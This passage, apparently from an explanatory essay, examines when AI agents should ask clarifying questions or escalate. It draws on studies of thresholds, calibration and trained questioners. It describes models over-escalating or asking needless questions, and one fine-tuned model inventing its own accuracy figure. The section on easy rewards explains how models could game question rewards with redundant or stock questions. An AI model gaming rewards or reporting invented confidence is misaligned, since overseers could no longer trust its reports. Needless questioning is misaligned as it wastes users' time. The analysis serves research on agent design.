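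Users may also answer without thinking. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the user wants fiscal quarters and presents this as the recommended option. A careful answer takes 5 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 8 minutes, for a gain of 3 minutes. Now suppose the user clicks the recommended option without reading it half of the time. The average answer then takes 2.5 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 4 minutes, so the gain falls to 1.5 minutes. A company that measured only response times, and assumed that the answers were right, would think the gain had risen to 5.5 minutes.

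The best threshold also differs between users. If an error wastes 20 minutes, the threshold is 95% for someone who can answer in 1 minute and 25% for someone who needs 15. A threshold of 60%, based on their average of 8 minutes, would suit neither. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. Such users might prefer an agent that states its assumptions and carries on, since they are likely to catch a mistake. But people who use the tool heavily may have been different from the start, and they may also give it harder tasks.

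### A threshold for each kind of action

A company could deal with some of these problems by setting thresholds for kinds of action instead of looking for one that fits everything. It would group actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. With a question that costs 5 minutes, the result might look like this:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
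| Choosing chart colours | 2 minutes | Never |
| Choosing quarters for a draft report | 20 minutes | Below 75% confidence |
| Choosing quarters for figures going to the board | 100 minutes | Below 95% confidence |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | Very high, irreversible | Always, unless the user has already authorised it |

The last row doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, because the agent needs permission as well as information. The other rows are starting points. The company could make agents ask less readily when many of them are waiting, or more readily when the user is watching the agent work.

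The ask rate of an agent that followed these rules perfectly would depend on its mix of tasks. Suppose its confidence is below 75% on a fifth of draft reports and below 95% on half of the reports for the board. In a department where 90% of reports are drafts and the rest are for the board, it would correctly ask on 23% of them. In a department where half are drafts, it would correctly ask on 35%. A target of 30% for both would cause needless questions in the first department and avoidable mistakes in the second.

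One risk is putting too many actions in the last row. Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, saying they cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers let them work undisturbed, but its argument is plausible because people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

For mistakes that are easy to undo, the company can test its thresholds. It could randomly assign draft reports to thresholds of 65%, 75% and 85%, then compare the total time users spend answering questions and correcting mistakes. Reviewers who don't know which threshold applied should check a sample of the finished reports, because users who answered more questions may overlook more errors. If 65% worked best, it would mean that mistakes do less harm or questions take more time than the company had assumed,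 or that the agent underestimates its own accuracy.

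## Correcting a model that asks too much or too little

An agent can ask at the right times because two of its faults cancel out. Suppose it overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points, but goes ahead only when its estimate is above 90%. It then asks whenever its true chance is below 75%, which is the right policy if an error is four times as bad as a question. A developer who corrected only its confidence would make it ask too often, because it would ask whenever its true chance was below 90%. Developers therefore need to know which part of the decision is at fault before changing anything, and to check the other parts afterwards.

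### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy for a wrong threshold is to tell the model how bad a mistake would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to their instructions to tell the models that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They kept the hints about accuracy and counted how often each model's choice matched the threshold rule. Random choices would match it half the time.

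| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved much only when it was given the ratio and could reason about what it implied. With reasoning alone, it made better predictions but escalated less, so it went ahead too often. GPT-5-mini, whose reasoning users can reduce but not switch off, made some use of the ratio from the start. The runs with more reasoning covered 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less precise.

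Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong, although the model had both numbers it needed. Both models began with low thresholds (56% and 53%), so the added sentence had to make them escalate more. The experiment doesn't show whether the same sentence would make an overcautious model, such as GPT-5-nano with its threshold of 91%, escalate less.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of whether to act or escalate. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 91%, the error rate is 9%. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, acting has an expected loss of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, compared with 1 for escalating, so the model should act. If an error is 20 times as bad, the expected loss from acting rises to 1.8 and the model should escalate. The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, and used six ratios,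 from 2 to 50, for how bad an error is relative to escalating.

The fine-tuned model made the right choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of data set and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth. These results include the film comparisons, which it was not trained on. When the researchers removed the hints, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

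The 84% makes the model look better than it was, because the fine-tuning had taught it to apply a threshold but not to judge its own accuracy. If a model always assumed an accuracy of 80%, the expected cost of acting would be 0.4 at a ratio of 2, 0.8 at 4, and 1.6 at 8. It would act on every case at the two lowest ratios and escalate every case at the others, however easy or hard the case was. This works at the lowest and highest ratios, because few cases are likely to have an accuracy below 50% or above 98%. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends more on the case, the fine-tuned model was right only 48–68% of the time.

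A company could use its own records to work out how often the agent's guesses are right. If the agent's past guesses about dates were right 82% of the time, the harness could include this figure in the agent's instructions, along with how serious an error would be. The company would need separate figures for different kinds of case, because a single average for all questions about dates would lead the agent to make the same choice every time, much like the model that always assumed 80%.

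### Noticing more gaps

Adjusting an agent's threshold for asking doesn't help with gaps it hasn't noticed, and telling it to ask more can make things worse. Suppose an agent notices 5 of the 10 gaps that matter in a batch of reports and asks about 4 of them. It also has slight doubts about 15 harmless details but doesn't ask about those. If the user tells it to ask whenever it has any doubt, it will ask 16 more questions, only one of which is useful. If each question takes the user 5 minutes and each error takes 20, the extra questions take 80 minutes and save 20, and the agent still misses the other 5 gaps.

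Elfeki and colleagues tried to improve detection itself by training Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one already answered. At the end of the task it earned up to 1 more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had asked about, but it earned nothing for solving the task.

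The researchers trained the model separately on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. On new tasks of the kind it had trained on, the model found more of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions targeted real ones. Changing only how readily the model asks would be unlikely to improve both, so the training seems to have made it better at detecting gaps or wording its questions. It also solved more tasks, and it improved by a smaller amount on the kind it hadn't trained on.

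Elfeki and colleagues see this transfer as their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill, recognising uncertainty it can't resolve. But in both kinds of task there were always three to five gaps, and the same simulated colleague answered narrow questions and rejected broad ones. The model could have improved on both by learning something simpler, that information is always missing and that it should ask about one detail at a time. Tasks with nothing missing would help distinguish these explanations, since only a model that had got better at recognising uncertainty would ask nothing.

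Sometimes an agent misses gaps because it hasn't looked in the right place. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that stops exploring too early may therefore need better tools or more steps rather than training on when to ask.

### Asking better questions

An agent can notice that information is missing and still ask for it in a way that gets no useful answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing information matters most. They removed details from reports of software problems and gave the shortened reports to a coding agent, whose success rate fell from 44% to 24%. Removing information about the error itself, such as the message that appeared when the program crashed, seemed to hurt performance most, although the ranking was uncertain. They also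 compared questions that users could answer with questions they couldn't. For example, a user can usually copy an error message but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal parts run.

They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent before the agent starts work. Its reward was the average of four scores:

- the share of its questions whose answers were not already in the report
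- the share that were neither generic nor close copies of one another
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full report contained the answer
- how much the kind of information it asked for had mattered in the earlier measurements.

A set of questions that failed on one score got no credit for the ones after it. The researchers then tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user:

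| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so their questions were about equally helpful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer. It asked about the error itself in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. When the researchers trained a version without the score for answerable questions, it solved only 24.4% of the problems, hardly more than with no questions. They suggest that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text.

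Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions met the researchers' standard for being answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5. A real user might know more or less than the full report contains. CLARITI also can't correct an agent that stops at the wrong moments, because it asks all its questions before the agent has looked at the code, and every report in the test had something missing.

A clear, answerable question can still be useless to a particular agent, which might have managed without the answer or might not know how to use it. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question helps a given agent. During training, they ran several copies of the agent forward from the same point in a conversation. Some copies first asked a particular question, while the others carried on as usual, which could include asking questions of their own. The difference in average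 results between the two groups is the value of that question to that agent. A second model, the controller, learned to predict these values, while the agent learned from the same runs which questions to ask and how to use the answers.

Suppose the copies that ask about the user's travel budget succeed 70% of the time and the others succeed 50% of the time. Asking then adds 20 percentage points to the success rate. If the agent later learns to work out the budget from earlier messages, and succeeds 70% of the time without asking, the question adds nothing, but a controller trained on the old results would keep recommending it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept retraining the controller as the agent improved. When they stopped updating it early, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

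With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. It also correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. In about half of the settings, though, its lead was smaller than the typical variation between training runs. Some of the improvement was in the agent itself, which still scored 59.5% in travel planning without the controller.

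CLEAT comes closer than CLARITI to correcting the whole decision, because its controller recommends a question only if it predicts that the agent will do better as a result. Zhang, Knox and Choi's labelling method also judged questions by what followed, but did not compare that with how the same agent would have continued without asking. But CLEAT accounts for the user's time only if the test penalizes questions. Otherwise, the controller will recommend a question for any expected gain, however small.

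### Working within the user's patience

A blunter remedy for too many questions is to limit them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to one, two or three optional questions per customer service task. Once a model reached its limit, the software blocked further questions and the model had to carry on without them. Exchanges that company policy required, such as checking a customer's identity, didn't count toward the limit.

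The researchers also measured how much of the user's attention each question took. An AI model rated how easy the question was to read, from 0 to 20, and how valuable the answer was likely to be, from 0 to 10. The cost of a question was then

1 + (1 − ease/20) + (1 − value/10)

A question about a shopper's preferred size that scored 16 for ease and 9 for value would have a burden score of 1.3. A request to confirm the shopper's only order might be just as easy to read but score 1 for value, and would have a burden score of 2.1. To check the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they found one conversation more tiring, it had the higher burden score 75% of the time.

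| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Fall in task score | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| One | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |

The average task score was 49.4 without a limit, and models limited to one question still achieved 86% of that. The researchers note that this makes limits look better than they are, because the models earned much of their score without asking anything. The last column gives a fairer picture. Instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%, less than any of the limits did.

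The right limit on questions depends on how well a model asks them. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it couldn't ask. GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. If users would give up 3 points of task score to avoid one unit of demand on their attention, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five with a limit of one. A single limit for all models would make some of them do worse, as a single rule would for radiologists of different skill.

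A limit also doesn't help a model choose which questions to drop. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues therefore had the model check each proposed question against a record of what the user had said and what the model had found out. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, with little loss in task score. The check removed 20% of the questions that scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those that scored 8 or above. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike, and task scores were lower for the same demand on the user's attention.

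In the shopping tasks, the bigger problem was questions the models never asked. Each simulated shopper had an average of seven unstated requirements, and the models learned only 31% of them even with no limit. The check made this slightly worse because it sometimes counted options listed on a product page as things the shopper wanted.

Another approach is to train a model to make good use of the few questions a user will answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details in each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its description.

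The researchers trained one version with patient users, who answered as many questions as there were hidden details, and another with impatient users, who could stop earlier. The chance that an impatient user would answer no more than *b* out of *B* questions was (*b*/*B*)^1.5. With ten hidden details, for example, an impatient user had a 35% chance of answering five questions or fewer.

The model recovered 28% of the hidden details from patient users before training and 78% after training with them. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from its questions. Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even when the model was tested with impatient users. In that test, the version trained with impatient users recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the version trained with patient users.

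The training didn't teach the model when to stop asking. The model always continued until it used up its questions or the user gave up, so it was never rewarded for stopping at a good moment. When the researchers let it decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. A developer who used this method to improve an agent's questions could therefore end up with one that asks too little.

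The researchers also tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people, who tried to recreate photographs they could see. The model kept asking questions until the person chose to stop. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per photograph with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner with the trained model, and their images were closer to the photographs. But its questions were longer, and the average number of words exchanged rose from 195 to 267. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. The longer questions may also have led some of them to stop.

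### Remedies tried on doctors

Health services can't retrain doctors as directly as developers retrain models. One widely used remedy is audit and feedback: measuring what doctors do, comparing it with a standard, and telling them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) reviews 292 randomised trials, about a third of which concerned ordering tests. The share of cases in which doctors followed the standard rose by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The average, which gave larger trials more weight, was 6.2 points, and the effect on test ordering was similar. If 60% of a hospital's scans met the guidelines, this would raise the figure to between 63% and 66%.

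Doctors who started further from the standard improved more. Feedback also seemed to work better when it covered the individual doctor instead of a team, compared performance with that of the best performers instead of the average, and included a specific plan. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that also differed in other ways, so the effects may have been smaller because researchers repeated feedback more often for habits that were harder to change.

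The emphasis on a specific plan makes sense, because a doctor who learns only that they order too many tests doesn't know which ones to drop. The right remedy also depends on the cause of the habit. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, which describes a planned trial on unnecessary antibiotics, notes that most earlier remedies assumed doctors didn't know the guidelines. Education may have little effect on doctors who know them and prescribe anyway.

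Meeker and colleagues tested other remedies in a 2016 trial with 248 clinicians at 47 American practices, according to the review *The effects of the primary health care providers' prescription behavior interventions*. Some clinicians had to type a justification when they prescribed an antibiotic. Others received emails comparing their own prescribing rate with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing among their peers, according to *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature*.

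*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot trial of the same remedies, shows how easily a remedy can get too much credit. For respiratory infections that don't call for antibiotics, prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers found no significant link between this fall and any of the remedies. All the clinicians had completed the same educational module beforehand, which may explain part of the fall. Similarly, if a company changed its agent's instructions and the agent then asked fewer questions, the company might credit the new instructions even though the tasks may have become clearer at the same time. To measure the effect of the new instructions, it would need to keep the old ones for a random share of tasks.

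Some of the effect of peer comparison can outlast the feedback. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* found that prescribing in primary care stayed moderately lower after monthly comparisons had ended. Because the study looked back at existing records, it can't establish that the feedback was the reason. An instruction to a model would normally stop having an effect once the developer removed it. A habit learned in training lasts longer, but the next round of training might remove it unintentionally.

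### Easy rewards and helpful users

A model can earn rewards for its questions without learning to ask useful ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe how this could happen with CLARITI. If a report says that a program failed with exit code 1, the model can ask what the exit code was. The user can answer, and the question is about the error, so it would score well on both counts without adding any information. The model could also learn a few stock questions, such as which version of the software the user has, and ask them about every problem. The scores for redundant and generic questions were meant to prevent both tricks. The researchers also used one AI model to judge questions during training and another during testing, so a trick that worked only on the first would not have improved the test results.

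The reward in Elfeki and colleagues' experiment allows more wasted questions. On a task with four gaps, a model that asks two good questions and stops earns 0.6 points for the questions and 0.5 for coverage, a total of 1.1. A model that finds all four gaps but also asks ten useless questions earns 1.2 for the good questions, loses 1.0 for the useless ones and gains 1.0 for coverage, a total of 1.2. The second model gets the higher reward even though its Ask-F1 is 44% and the first model's is 67%. In the experiment, training increased the share of good questions, so the model hadn't raised its reward by asking many useless ones.

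These numbers also set a threshold for asking. With four gaps, a question about a new one earns 0.3 points directly and 0.25 through coverage, while a wasted question loses 0.1. On average, the model therefore gains by asking whenever it is more than about 15% sure that it has found a real gap. This threshold is sensible when every gap causes failure. In an office where most gaps are harmless, a model with the same threshold would interrupt people far too often, and its developer might have to retrain it with different rewards.

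DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model is more flexible because it takes the cost ratio from its instructions. The same model could escalate readily for a bank and rarely for a film recommendation service. However, someone has to supply the ratio, and the researchers acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or change with the situation. They tested prompting without fine-tuning at only one ratio, so it is unclear how well it would work at others.

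All of these training experiments used simulated users, except for that fine-tuning, which used records of people's decisions. The results can depend on how much information simulated users volunteer. In one test with a limit of one question, checking questions against the record raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the model asked about. The same check lowered the score by 2.5 points when users followed the tests' original instructions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of simulated user is more realistic.

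The experiment with 76 people is the best evidence here that training with simulated users can help real ones. But those people could look at the photograph whenever the model asked about it. A manager who asks for a quarterly report, by contrast, may not have decided which quarters to use, or may need to check with a colleague. Developers could make training more realistic by adding simulated users who reply late, change their minds or don't know the answer. They could then test whether the model learns when asking these users isn't worthwhile.
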